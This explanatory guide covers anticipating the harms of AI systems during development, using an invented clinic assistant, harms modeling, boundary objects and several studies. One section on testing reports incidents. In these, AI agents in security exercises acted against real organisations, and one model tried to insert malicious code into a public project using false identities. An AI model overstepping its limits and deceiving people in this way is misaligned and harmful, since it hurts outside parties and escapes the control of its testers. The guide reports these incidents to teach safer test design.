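# Anticipating the harms of an AI system during development and making them clear to the whole team

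## What it means to analyse harm before a system is released

Harm analysis means asking, while a team is still building an AI system, whom the system might hurt, how, and what to change. Engineers do it with designers, product managers, lawyers and support staff, and sometimes with people outside the company whom the system will affect. If the team records the analysis on a template and someone outside the team reviews it, the document is usually called an impact assessment. Regulations, company policies and academic conferences now call for some of this work, as Katzman, Dillahunt and Green note in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (2025). Microsoft has its own method, called harms modeling.

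In an invented example, a clinic is building an AI assistant that answers patients' messages, books appointments and requests repeat prescriptions. Patients send 20,000 messages a month, 200 of them urgent.

### The basic terms

A man writes to the clinic on a Friday evening to say that his chest feels tight and ask for an appointment. The assistant treats this as a booking request and offers him Tuesday. If he is having a heart attack and waits, the damage to his heart is the *harm*. A harm can affect a person, a group or an institution, and it can be lost money, a lost opportunity or humiliation as well as injury.

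The *hazard* is the urgent message in the routine queue. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions, but often does not. The man may have pulled a muscle, or his wife may call an ambulance. *Risk* combines the possible harm with its likelihood and severity. If the assistant misses one urgent message in 20, ten a month go into the wrong queue. How many of those ten patients are harmed depends on what is wrong with them and how soon a person reads the message.

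Now the clinic has a nurse read every message that mentions the chest or breathing. This is a *mitigation*, a change to the system, its use or its surroundings that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Some patients will describe a heart attack as bad indigestion, and the nurse will never see their messages. The risk to them is *residual risk*, the risk that remains after mitigation. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, runs or is affected by the system. Here the stakeholders include the patient, the nurse, and a woman who never writes messages and who telephones to find that the assistant has given the week's appointments to patients who write.

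Most of this vocabulary comes from older kinds of engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the clinic, these would be how many patients write about something urgent, how often the assistant misreads them, and whether anyone notices in time. The guide counts only harm to health, property and the environment, which is too narrow for AI developers because it excludes harms such as humiliation.

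The guide defines hazards more loosely, as any potential source of harm. In *STPA Handbook*, a safety engineering manual, Leveson and Thomas (2018) insist that a hazard be a state of the system itself, so that engineers can act on it. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, for example, whether anyone dies depends on the wind, which engineers can't control, but they can do something about the release. Similarly, the clinic's developers can do little about a patient's heart.

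The word "safe" needs care because the public tends to understand it as protection from every hazard. ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding, since every product carries some risk, and would rather manufacturers wrote "protective helmet" than "safety helmet". A developer who tells colleagues that the assistant is safe gives them very little information, whereas they could check a claim that it sends nine in ten messages about chest pain to a nurse within five minutes.

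People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) draws on a year of classifying about 100 AI incidents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The annotators agreed most readily about deaths and much less about harms that nobody can observe directly. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so fans watching from home missed the match. Some people would say the fans were merely disappointed, while others would say they were distressed and therefore harmed. If a team does not settle such questions in advance, it will have to argue about them later, when they concern its own product.

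### Harms that have not happened yet

Hoffmann and Frase call harm that has already occurred a "harm event", and harm that nearly happened or reasonably could happen a "harm issue". Their example of an issue is snow-blindness in self-driving cars. Bad weather degrades a car's sensor data, so the car has trouble detecting lanes and obstacles. Developers can find such a weakness in testing, before anyone is hurt.

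In a companion essay, CSET divide harms more finely, into four categories. Some harms have *occurred*, such as the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018. A harm is *probable* if a system already in use has a known weakness and identifiable people are exposed to it. It is *implied* if there is good evidence for it but no confirmed case. In a 2020 study, for instance, researchers trained a model on common X-ray datasets and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients. They did not examine any product used in hospitals, but products trained on the same data would probably share the fault. CSET reserve the last category, *speculative* harms, mostly for thought experiments, such as an American AI system launching nuclear weapons by accident when no such system exists.

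On that scale, no harm from an unreleased product can be probable, because nobody is exposed to the product yet. Developers therefore need a wider sense of "speculative". A *speculative harm* is one that nobody has yet observed from the system but that could plausibly arise from it. The harm to the man with the tight chest is speculative in this sense even if assistants at other clinics have made the same mistake, so a speculative harm can still have strong evidence behind it.

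### Two traditions

Safety and security engineers ask how a system fails or how somebody might attack it. They often learn the most from failures in which nothing broke. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The device and the ferry both worked as intended. Engineers have developed methods for tracing such an outcome back to its causes, including interactions between parts that each work correctly.

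Security specialists have a similar practice called threat modeling, in which people study a description of a system to find what might go wrong with its security or privacy. A group of practitioners reduced it to four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. They say the people who should do it are "You. Everyone." and warn against leaving it to one gifted colleague.

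Design researchers and scholars of technology policy start from the people who will live with a technology, an approach called *anticipatory governance*. David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It developed around nanotechnology in the United States, when hardly anyone knew what the products would be. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes a project at Arizona State University that sought to get people to discuss the social effects of a technology whose outcomes nobody knew. It did this partly by limiting the discussion to plausible futures, which raised the problem of what makes a future plausible. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, likewise aims to show possible futures, since nobody can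 predict the future as such.

Products that work show most clearly what harm analysis adds to engineering. Katzman and colleagues imagine a chatbot for American veterans who are waiting to see a mental health counsellor. An engineer would look for bad advice and leaked data. But if the chatbot is popular, officials may cite its high usage and cut the in-person service. Veterans who need a human counsellor will then wait longer, a harm that no test of the chatbot's answers would reveal.

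Katzman and colleagues reviewed safety engineering, anticipatory governance and the academic study of futures, and concluded that computer scientists mistakenly treat anticipation as prediction. In their view, anticipation should combine foresight with action. A team plans who takes part and what to examine, foresees possible harms, acts on what it foresaw, then evaluates its process. Accuracy is a poor measure of success, because if the clinic foresees the chest-pain failure and prevents it, the work has succeeded even though the forecast was, narrowly speaking, wrong.

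The same approach has been applied to lawmaking. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round survey, conducted in 2024, of 29 European AI experts on how to keep regulation from going out of date. The experts disagreed about much but came to agree that putting the law into practice and enforcing it would matter more than its original scope or technical detail. This is the judgment of a small panel, but it fits the point about action.

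### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began asking authors to state how others might misuse their work and what would happen if it failed. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 of the first conference papers to appear online to see how authors responded.

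Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow a distinction that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew in 1962 between two ways a forecast can fail. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster cannot believe that a new thing is possible. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster accepts that it is possible but does not picture its future fully enough. Boyarskaya and colleagues thought AI researchers had plenty of nerve but lacked a full picture of who would encounter their systems and in what circumstances. For example, a program that judges whether a product review is positive or negative seems harmless, but it could do harm if used to predict suicidal intent, as some people had done.

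In the statements, some authors counted only war or mass disaster as harm, or took "benefit" to mean benefit to companies and governments. Theorists suggested that working on theory excused them from considering harm. Others put the responsibility on future users with bad motives, or used the statement to promote their work. A few did better, and one paper acknowledged that it might make crowd workers' paid labelling unnecessary. Boyarskaya and colleagues doubted that checklists would reliably solve the problem, because a general list misses what is particular to a system and can narrow what people think to look for.

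These findings date from 2020, before chatbots reached a mass public, and wider lists of harms have appeared since. They also come from a small convenience sample, with no count of how often each fault occurred. More important, failure of imagination was offered as a conjecture. Authors who want a paper accepted have reasons to keep quiet about harms they can easily imagine. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, combines the two explanations, arguing that people have no instinct for predicting how AI systems will misbehave, and that those who could learn to, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to try. If she is right, better brainstorming will help with only half of the problem, and the other half requires someone who can insist on an answer.

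### Acting early and knowing enough

Early analysis is attractive because design decisions get harder to change as a project goes on. In its first month, the clinic's team can easily decide that the assistant will not handle prescriptions. A year later there is a contract with the pharmacy's software supplier, the receptionists have new duties, and the same decision means throwing away work that people have paid for. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage. The figure comes from a report on buying aircraft, and software is easier to alter than an airframe, so it is not a reliable estimate for AI. It is still plausible that many of the decisions that affect an AI system's safety are made early. Leveson and Thomas add that protections added late usually cost more and work less well.

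A software team also can't count on a slow rollout to reveal problems while few people are exposed. Seth Lazar recalls in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that by 2010 research on predicting which links people click could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months.

Early in development, a team has little information about the harms its system could cause. The clinic's team has no record of how patients phrase an emergency to a machine, and it may not have chosen a model yet. David Collingridge described this problem in 1982, in a passage that Boyarskaya and colleagues quote: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Likelihood is the hardest thing to estimate. According to Leveson and Thomas, nobody can know the probability of a hazard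 before there is a detailed design, and with software perhaps not even then. They have seen project teams dismiss hazards as "marginal" at this stage even though someone had described a reasonable way for them to occur.

The dilemma has no clean solution, but repeating the analysis makes it much less serious. In an early pass, the team can ask which outcomes would be bad and which would be hard to undo, and leave the probabilities until there is something to measure. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls for analysis that is both early and frequent, and ISO/IEC likewise treat assessing and reducing risk as a repeated process. Lazar also proposes considering only plausible extensions of existing systems, in institutions roughly like today's, and asking which features of a system make a bad outcome more likely. In the first month, a team can't answer whether an assistant will harm patients, but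 it can find out what happens to a message that the assistant misreads at six on a Friday.

### The objection that nobody can anticipate everything

Companies whose products have done damage often say, correctly, that they could not have anticipated everything. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who directs the safety research centre CASMI, objects to using this as a reason not to look for harms at all. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, he translates the companies' statement as "we can't anticipate everything, so we are not going to at all". A search will miss some harms, but it can still find others. He suggests looking at what similar systems have done before, changing one's assumptions about the product to see what follows, and asking people who know the field to write good and bad scenarios. Hammond concedes that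 none of these is certain to turn anything up. His argument shows why a team should look, but it would take experiments to learn how much the team will find.

Critics raise sharper objections than the one he answers. They say that speculation about AI lends credibility to companies' hype, draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today, and rests on predictions that keep turning out false. Lazar accepts much of this but gives an example where he thinks speculation helped. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. In his view, the damage has been smaller than their writings suggested it would be, precisely because they spoke up. He may be right, but nobody can count the harms that did not happen, and serious harms still occurred. Hoffmann and Frase recount how the Dutch tax authority's risk model, which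 treated a second nationality as a warning sign, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The objection about present harms has less force against a product team than against a research field, because the clinic's developers are worrying about patients who will be writing in next spring.

The work follows a rough order. The team describes the system in words that people in every role can understand, looks for possible harms, traces them to their causes and ranks them. It must then explain the important harms to everyone on the team in terms they can act on. Team members change the design, test the changes and take responsibility for the remaining risk, and someone with the authority to refuse release decides whether to go ahead. The team then evaluates the analysis and starts again, because the system has usually changed in the meantime.

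## Describing the system so that every role can question it

Harm analysis starts with a description of the system that everyone on the team can understand. It covers what the system is for, who will use it, what data and model it relies on, which tools it can use, and what it may do with them without approval. It also lists the system's known limits and says when a person checks its work. If the description left out that a clinic's AI assistant can send prescription requests by itself, a lawyer on the team probably wouldn't think to ask what happens when it sends the wrong one.

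Most teams already have a description of their system, usually written by engineers for engineers. An engineer at the clinic might record that the assistant has "97 percent recall on urgent messages", where recall is the share of urgent messages that the system recognises. The statement is accurate, but a nurse can do little with it. Suppose the engineer writes instead that the assistant recognises 194 of the 200 urgent messages in a month and treats the other six as routine, so that a patient with chest pain may get an appointment for next Tuesday. The nurse can then ask who will see those six messages over a weekend. The designer can ask what the reply looks like to a frightened patient, and the lawyer can ask whether anyone has told patients not to use the service in an emergency.

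### What goes wrong at the handover

For *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build AI products in the United States: four developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone technical should draft the plan for a new system, because other people misjudge what is feasible. "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve," one said of a product manager. But five described breakdowns when the draft passed to colleagues in other roles. Three said plans were too technical or too scattered for anyone else to see how the team had reached its decisions or where the risks might be.

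Two of the eight interviewees said that people in non-technical roles depended heavily on developers to interpret the plan. This is a particular problem for harm analysis because a reviewer who needs the developer to explain the design will probably also hear the developer's view of its risks. The interviewees found project trackers slow to set up and shared documents too general for discussing harms, so teams relied on improvised explanations and meetings, which four interviewees considered inefficient or unnecessary.

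Eight interviews can't show how common these troubles are. A larger survey of software developers, *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), suggests that they notice outdated documentation more often. Among 157 respondents concerned with documentation and collaboration, 45.9 percent wanted help keeping documents consistent with the code they describe, while 12.7 percent wanted help adapting technical updates for different audiences. But developers are the least likely to suffer from a document that only developers understand. Both faults matter, because even a clear document will mislead every role if it describes an outdated version of the system.

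The developers in the survey wanted AI to do much of this writing, and it can keep a list of data sources up to date. It is less useful for recording the reasons behind a choice, because they often appear nowhere in the code. If the clinic's engineer let the assistant send prescription requests without approval because a doctor complained about the number of clicks, the engineer has to record that reason.

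### Boundary objects

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer described how amateurs and professional scientists had worked together at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The two groups shared specimens, field notes and maps but used them for different ends. Star and Griesemer called such shared things *boundary objects*, meaning artefacts that different professions can all use, each for its own purposes. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn about AI, says a boundary object must be robust enough to keep a core that everybody shares and flexible enough to meet its users' different needs.

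AI systems need such an object because each profession sees something different in them. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, one system can be an artefact for engineers to build, a legal object to assess and an organisational object to manage. For example, a description might say, "The assistant can send a repeat-prescription request to the pharmacy without a person approving it." An engineer reads this as a permission in the software, a pharmacist sees a request that no colleague has checked, and a lawyer wonders who would be responsible for a mistake. Because they have all read the same sentence, the pharmacist and the lawyer can both tell that their concern has changed when the engineer withdraws the permission.

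People have since stretched the term. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators examine an AI system together. It repeats an older criticism that "boundary object" has become a catch-all for anything open to more than one interpretation. A vague slide would qualify, even though everyone at the clinic can agree that the assistant "supports patients" and still disagree about what it should do. A description helps only if it is specific enough to reveal such disagreements.

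The same paper recommends shared dashboards with different access for different roles. This is sensible for a large system, because a lawyer does not need every training setting. But the dashboards work only if every view draws on the same facts. Otherwise the lawyer may approve a version of the assistant that the engineers have already stopped building.

### An experiment with stages and personas

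Wu and colleagues built AI LEGO, a web tool, to turn a development plan into a boundary object. The developer fills in a block for each stage of the work: problem formulation, task definition, dataset construction, model definition, training, testing and feedback. They call this the "eight-stage worksheet", although it has only seven named stages. Each block has a prompt above it to guide the developer's description. For dataset construction, for example, the developer describes where the data come from and how the team prepares them.

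A designer or product manager then opens the same block and finds a matching question for reviewers. Under testing, the developer has listed the measures of success, and the reviewer considers whether they are enough. Under feedback, the reviewer considers whether the system fits the place where people will use it. The reviewer's comment stays attached to the block, so the developer can see which design choice is in question.

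The full version of the tool also has *personas*, fictional people whom the system might affect. The reviewer can write them or have GPT-4, a language model, generate them. GPT-4 then writes what each persona might worry about when reading the plan.

To test the tool, Wu and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners, none of whom had been in the interviews, and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The project briefs came from real AI incidents, with the names removed, and covered an image generator, a gunshot detector, a résumé screener, a system for allocating vaccines and one for setting credit limits. Each developer drafted three plans, one in a plain Google Docs document and two in AI LEGO. The product manager and designer then reviewed the plans separately, for about 15 minutes each. They had Microsoft's harms modeling table for the Google Docs plan,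 the stage checklist for one AI LEGO plan, and the checklist with personas for the other. The order varied between teams.

| What the reviewer had | Problematic design choices found (average) | Likelihood rating of the harms, out of 4 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain document and Microsoft's table | 1.9 | 2 |
| Stage checklist | 3.7 | 3 |
| Stage checklist and personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

The 12 reviewers found nearly three times as many harms with the full tool as with the document, and all the differences in number were statistically significant. The harms they found with either version of AI LEGO were also rated more likely than those they found with the document, although adding personas made no clear difference to these ratings. Wu and colleagues detected no difference in severity, but with 12 reviewers they could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so they may have missed a modest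 one.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better description. Five reviewers complained of unclear jargon in the plain documents and none did with AI LEGO, which suggests that the worksheet made the developers' plans easier to understand. But the reviewers who got the clearer plans also got a different set of questions, and they may have commented more because they had seven blocks, each with an empty comment field, instead of one table.

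The count also gives equal weight to very different findings. One reviewer wrote that a faulty gunshot detector could lead to an innocent person being mistaken for the shooter, while another wrote that an image generator might be unable to design company logos. The briefs came from real incidents, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often reviewers found the harm that had actually occurred. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced each one, but they had an interest in the result, and their ratings agreed only moderately before they discussed them.

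Unlike in most real teams, the members were also strangers, the reviewers worked alone, and nobody took the comments back to the developer for a second draft. The study therefore shows that individual reviewers can find more problems in 15 minutes, but not whether a team would change its design as a result. It also assumed cooperative colleagues and did not address how to motivate reluctant ones.

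Eight of the 12 reviewers credited their better results mostly to the personas. One, a designer, said the personas revealed effects on jobs and money that were "not very obvious", but was uneasy that they were "all AI-generated" and could not tell which harms were real or urgent without doing research. Wu and colleagues agree that personas are a starting point and no substitute for consulting real people. Their own sample persona for the résumé screener is an overworked hiring manager who wants to buy such a tool. A rejected applicant would have been a better choice. A newer model than GPT-4 would write more convincing personas, but it would still lack information about how the patients of a particular clinic live.

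For a team that wants to copy the worksheet, the main gap is that its stages, which come from an older account of how people build machine learning models, have no block for the tools a system can operate, its permissions or the people who check its work. This matters less for a résumé screener than for the clinic assistant, which acts on patients' behalf, so that much of the danger comes from what it is allowed to do. Two participants also preferred the plain document because it left more room to explore, so a box for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere is worth adding.

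### What the task needs and what the model can deliver

A clear description can reveal that a project is a bad idea. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Mismatches* that some AI systems are set up to fail before anyone writes code, because the task needs better performance than a model can realistically achieve with the available data. They define performance as how well the system does a job that somebody needs done. For example, a voicemail transcript is still useful with a few wrong words, but a court transcript is not.

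Saxena and colleagues examined 774 cases of AI in use: 261 cases of harm (after merging similar incidents), 449 case studies from industry, and 64 widely used applications, such as Siri. Five researchers met weekly for a year to work out what separated the troubled projects from the others, and arrived at seven *matrices*. Each is a three-by-three grid on which a team places its idea.

| Matrix | What the team compares |
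|---|---|
| Required performance | The performance it expects from the model, and the least the task needs |
| Disparate performance | The gap it expects between groups of people, and how important it is to avoid one |
| Cost of errors | The performance it expects, and how severe the consequences of an error are |
| Data quality | The quality of its data, and how well the task tolerates poor data |
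| Model unobservables | The importance of facts missing from the data, and their effect on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how far they tolerate them |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easily someone can notice an error, and how much effort it takes to correct |

The main judgments are about required performance, disparities and the harm caused by errors. The other matrices help a team make these judgments. Poor data and missing facts are reasons to expect less of the model, and an error that nobody notices is likely to do more damage.

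Two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show why this belongs in the description. Both use the county's records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the estimate to hotline workers who are deciding whether to investigate a family, so an error can separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. Hello Baby uses its estimate to offer help to parents of newborns, who can refuse it. Families the model misses can still use services open to everyone. Saxena and colleagues judged the records good enough for Hello Baby but not for the screening tool.

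A plan that listed only the model and the data would make these two systems look almost the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore have a team begin by writing down the action the system supports, the inference it makes and the data it learns from. For the clinic's assistant, the inference might be that a message is routine, and the action might be to offer an appointment for the following week.

A model may not need to perform as well on a task if people check its output. The language-learning company Duolingo had a model draft exercises, and its teaching experts often kept about three sentences in ten. The website Gizmodo published its own bot's articles without an editor's review, including a chronological list of Star Wars films with errors. Saxena and colleagues thought language models lacked the sense of time needed for such a list. The articles date from 2023 and models have improved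 a lot since then, so a team should measure what its own model can do and date the result.

The matrices are useful for discussion, but nobody has shown that they predict harm. Saxena and colleagues placed the paired cases on the grids themselves, after the outcomes were known, and it is much easier to see a mismatch in a project that has already failed. They also left out deliberate misuse and unintended privacy violations, and the method doesn't cover harms from a system that works well. For example, the popular chatbot for veterans that Katzman and colleagues imagined could pass on all seven grids and still give officials an excuse to cut counselling.

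### Testing and internal use

A system can do harm before its release, so the description also has to cover the tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running a security exercise for AI agents on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer refused. The investigation found no resulting harm, but it identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

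The set-up explains much of what happened. The testers had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended limits. The exercise had no live monitoring, and general security monitoring raised an alarm three days after the activity began on 25 July.

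AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests and no longer is. A standard setting is easy to overlook, but if the system description gives a date and a reason for every permission, someone has an occasion to question each one when a stronger model arrives.

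In four other incidents the description was wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company had trouble finding the affected tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have been online, then found a set it had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It eventually widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An accurate record of what each test could reach would presumably have saved much of that work.

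There is little reason to think that a better description would have restrained the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the AISI exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The description is for the people who set up the test, and they have to enforce its limits by technical means. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

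The clinic's developers face a more ordinary version of the same problem. If they test the assistant on real messages while it is connected to the pharmacy, it can order somebody's medicine. Before any patient sees it, receptionists may then spend a month trying a version with wider access than the final product will have. The description therefore needs to state what the assistant can access and who is monitoring it, separately for the tests, the staff trial and the public service.

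### The clinic assistant on one page

The clinic and its figures are invented. Its team tested the assistant on a month of messages that nurses had already sorted.

| | The clinic assistant |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Answer patients' messages, book appointments, request repeat prescriptions and pass urgent messages to a nurse |
| **People affected** | Patients who write, relatives who write for them, patients who telephone instead, nurses, receptionists and pharmacy staff |
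| **Data** | The message, the appointment calendar and the patient's list of repeat prescriptions; no access to the rest of the medical record |
| **Model** | A general language model from an outside company; the team repeats its tests before accepting a new version |
| **Tools and permissions** | Can book and move appointments and send repeat-prescription requests to the pharmacy without approval; cannot start a medicine or change a dose |
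| **Limits** | Of 20,000 messages a month, 200 are urgent. The assistant recognises 194 and treats 6 as routine. Of the 200, 30 come from people writing in a second language, and 3 of the 6 misses are among these |
| **Human checks** | A nurse reads every message that the assistant marks as urgent; receptionists look through the others on the next working day |
| **Tests and staff trial** | Tests use made-up messages or stored ones without names, and copies of the booking and pharmacy systems with no outside connection. In the staff trial the assistant only drafts replies, and a receptionist sends them |
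| **Upkeep** | The product manager updates the page, with a date and a reason, whenever the model, a permission or a check changes |

A page like this leaves out a lot, but it is enough for the team to start debating the system. When the team traces causes, it will also want a diagram of who and what controls each action.

The designer might start with the people writing in a second language. The assistant misses 6 of 200 urgent messages, or 3 percent, but it misses 3 of the 30 from second-language writers (10 percent) and 3 of the other 170 (just under 2 percent). If an engineer had reported only that the assistant catches 97 percent of urgent messages, nobody would have had a reason to look for this gap. These figures cover only one month. If the six misses had fallen at random among the 200 messages, three or more would have landed in the smaller group about 4 percent of the time. Chance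 is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation, and the team needs more messages before it can say how large the gap is.

The product manager can use the comparison from *AI Mismatches* to see that the assistant's jobs need different levels of performance. A patient usually notices when the assistant books the wrong time and moves the appointment, but if it misses an urgent message on a Friday evening, no one at the clinic may notice until Monday. A success rate that is good enough for bookings may be unacceptable for emergencies, and the team could decide to keep one job and drop the other.

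The nurse asks how many routine messages the assistant wrongly marks as urgent. That number is missing from the page because the engineer has not counted them yet. If the assistant gets even one in a hundred of the 19,800 routine messages a month wrong, she will have 198 false alarms to read, slightly more than the 194 real emergencies it sends her.

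## Imagining who could be harmed and how

Once everyone can read the description, the team can ask whom the system might hurt. A structured session helps. The team lists what people will use the system for, including unintended uses, then whom those uses affect, and then how each of those people could be harmed. Harms come last because a word like "privacy" means little until somebody specifies whose privacy is at risk and who might violate it.

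Microsoft's harms modeling follows roughly this order. As of 2026, Microsoft calls it an "informal framework" for product teams and compares it to threat modeling in security. An earlier Microsoft overview, *Responsible innovation*, also described a game called Judgment Call and a panel of affected people called Community Jury. The current overview mentions neither, but teams can still use both.

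### A session, step by step

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* says one person can do the exercise alone, but that it works best with a group of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers. Microsoft's guide to formal impact assessments also treats listing the intended uses and stakeholders as teamwork. The clinic should add a nurse and a receptionist, who know what patients actually write.

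The session starts with a list of intended uses, one per line, which the clinic's team can copy from its description of the assistant. Next to these, the team lists the uses it can foresee but did not plan. Patients will ask whether a rash is serious. Parents will write for their children, and grown children for their parents, using whichever account is already open. A few people will want someone else's medicine, or will want to know where a patient will be on a particular day.

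The team next identifies the stakeholders, whom Microsoft groups into project sponsors, builders, direct and indirect stakeholders, and marginalised populations. Indirect stakeholders can include bystanders, institutions that deal with the system, future generations and even historic buildings. The team asks what customers and non-customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them. A team that asked only about harm would probably miss, for example, that an old man who values his weekly chat with the receptionist loses it even if the assistant works perfectly.

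A team that treats marginalised people as a separate group can write "elderly patients" there and move on. Asking who is worst placed within each group of stakeholders is more useful. Among the clinic's patients, that might be people who read poorly, write in a second language or share a phone.

Microsoft offers a fill-in sentence for each of four situations. For the clinic, they might read:

- Intended use: if the assistant requests a repeat prescription, a patient whose hospital doctor has just stopped that medicine could take it again.
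- Unintended use: if a mother asks the assistant about her baby's fever, the baby could go without urgent care.
- System error: if the assistant fails to recognise an urgent message, a patient could wait until Monday with a heart attack.
- Misuse: a former partner could use the assistant to find out when a patient will be at the clinic.

Engineers are used to the third sentence, but the first is at least as useful because it makes people look for harm that a system can cause even when it is working.

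To find more possible harms, the team goes through the four areas in Microsoft's *Types of harm*. The first is physical and emotional injury. One question in this area is when a human could intervene, and Microsoft's example is an automatic door that fails to detect a wheelchair during an evacuation. If a message is missed at the clinic on a Friday evening, nobody could intervene until Monday morning.

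The second area is denial of consequential services, which covers lost opportunities and lost money. Microsoft asks what skills, equipment or connectivity people need to get the most out of the technology, which should prompt the team to consider patients who only telephone. It also asks how the technology might affect the need for an existing workforce, which in this case is the receptionists.

The third area is infringement of human rights, which includes loss of dignity, liberty and privacy and, less obviously, damage to the environment. It helps to ask how people could contest a decision, since a patient whose message the assistant has marked as routine may not know that there was a decision. The last area, erosion of social and democratic structures, is mostly about manipulation and inequality. Much of it has little to do with a clinic, but it also covers loss of skills. For example,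 after a year with the assistant, receptionists may be worse at recognizing an emergency from a caller's voice.

Microsoft then has the team rate the harms in a separate step. The list of harms will be incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found the fewest problems when they had a plain document and Microsoft's table.

### What a taxonomy adds and hides

The team can also check its list against a harm taxonomy. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms they describe into five groups.

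| Group | What goes wrong | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system stereotypes, demeans, erases or alienates a social group, or labels people in ways they did not choose | The assistant asks a married woman for her husband's number; she has a wife |
| Allocative | People lose opportunities or money because the system distributes them unfairly | Patients who telephone find the week's appointments gone |
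| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups, who get less benefit or have to work harder for it | A patient rewrites her message three times in simpler English |
| Interpersonal | People lose control, privacy, health or well-being, or someone uses the system to abuse them | A man reads his former partner's appointments |
| Social system | Knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment suffers | Other clinics copy the assistant and close their telephone lines |

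The groups help separate problems that look alike. If patients who write in a second language get fewer appointments, the harm is allocative. If they get the same appointments but with twice the effort, it is a quality-of-service harm, which would not appear in the clinic's booking figures. Shelby and colleagues cite research that found speech recognition word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Speakers had to change how they talked to make up for such errors.

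An empty group on the clinic's list is a reason to look again, although the group may rightly be empty. One event can also belong in several groups.

The taxonomy also makes some harms easy to overlook. The worst outcome at a clinic is a patient's death, which falls under "diminished health and well-being", one of four kinds of interpersonal harm. That heading also covers distress and damaged reputations, so a team that gave each heading equal time would spend very little of it on heart attacks. The harm to a nurse who has to read hundreds of false alarms is also hard to classify. "Increased labor" in the taxonomy means the extra effort that some social groups need to make a product work for them, and worse working conditions appear only as a broad economic harm.

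These gaps partly reflect how Shelby and colleagues built the taxonomy. When terms overlapped, they usually kept the most common one in the literature, and they condensed 66 separate codes into the four kinds of interpersonal harm. They acknowledge that their sources are mainly academic and Eurocentric and leave out the work of community campaigners. They also warn that a taxonomy can hinder the imagination it is meant to support. A team can reduce this danger by writing its own list before opening the taxonomy.

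### Assuming that the project failed

In a *premortem*, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in the Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all. The manager then uses the reasons to strengthen the plan.

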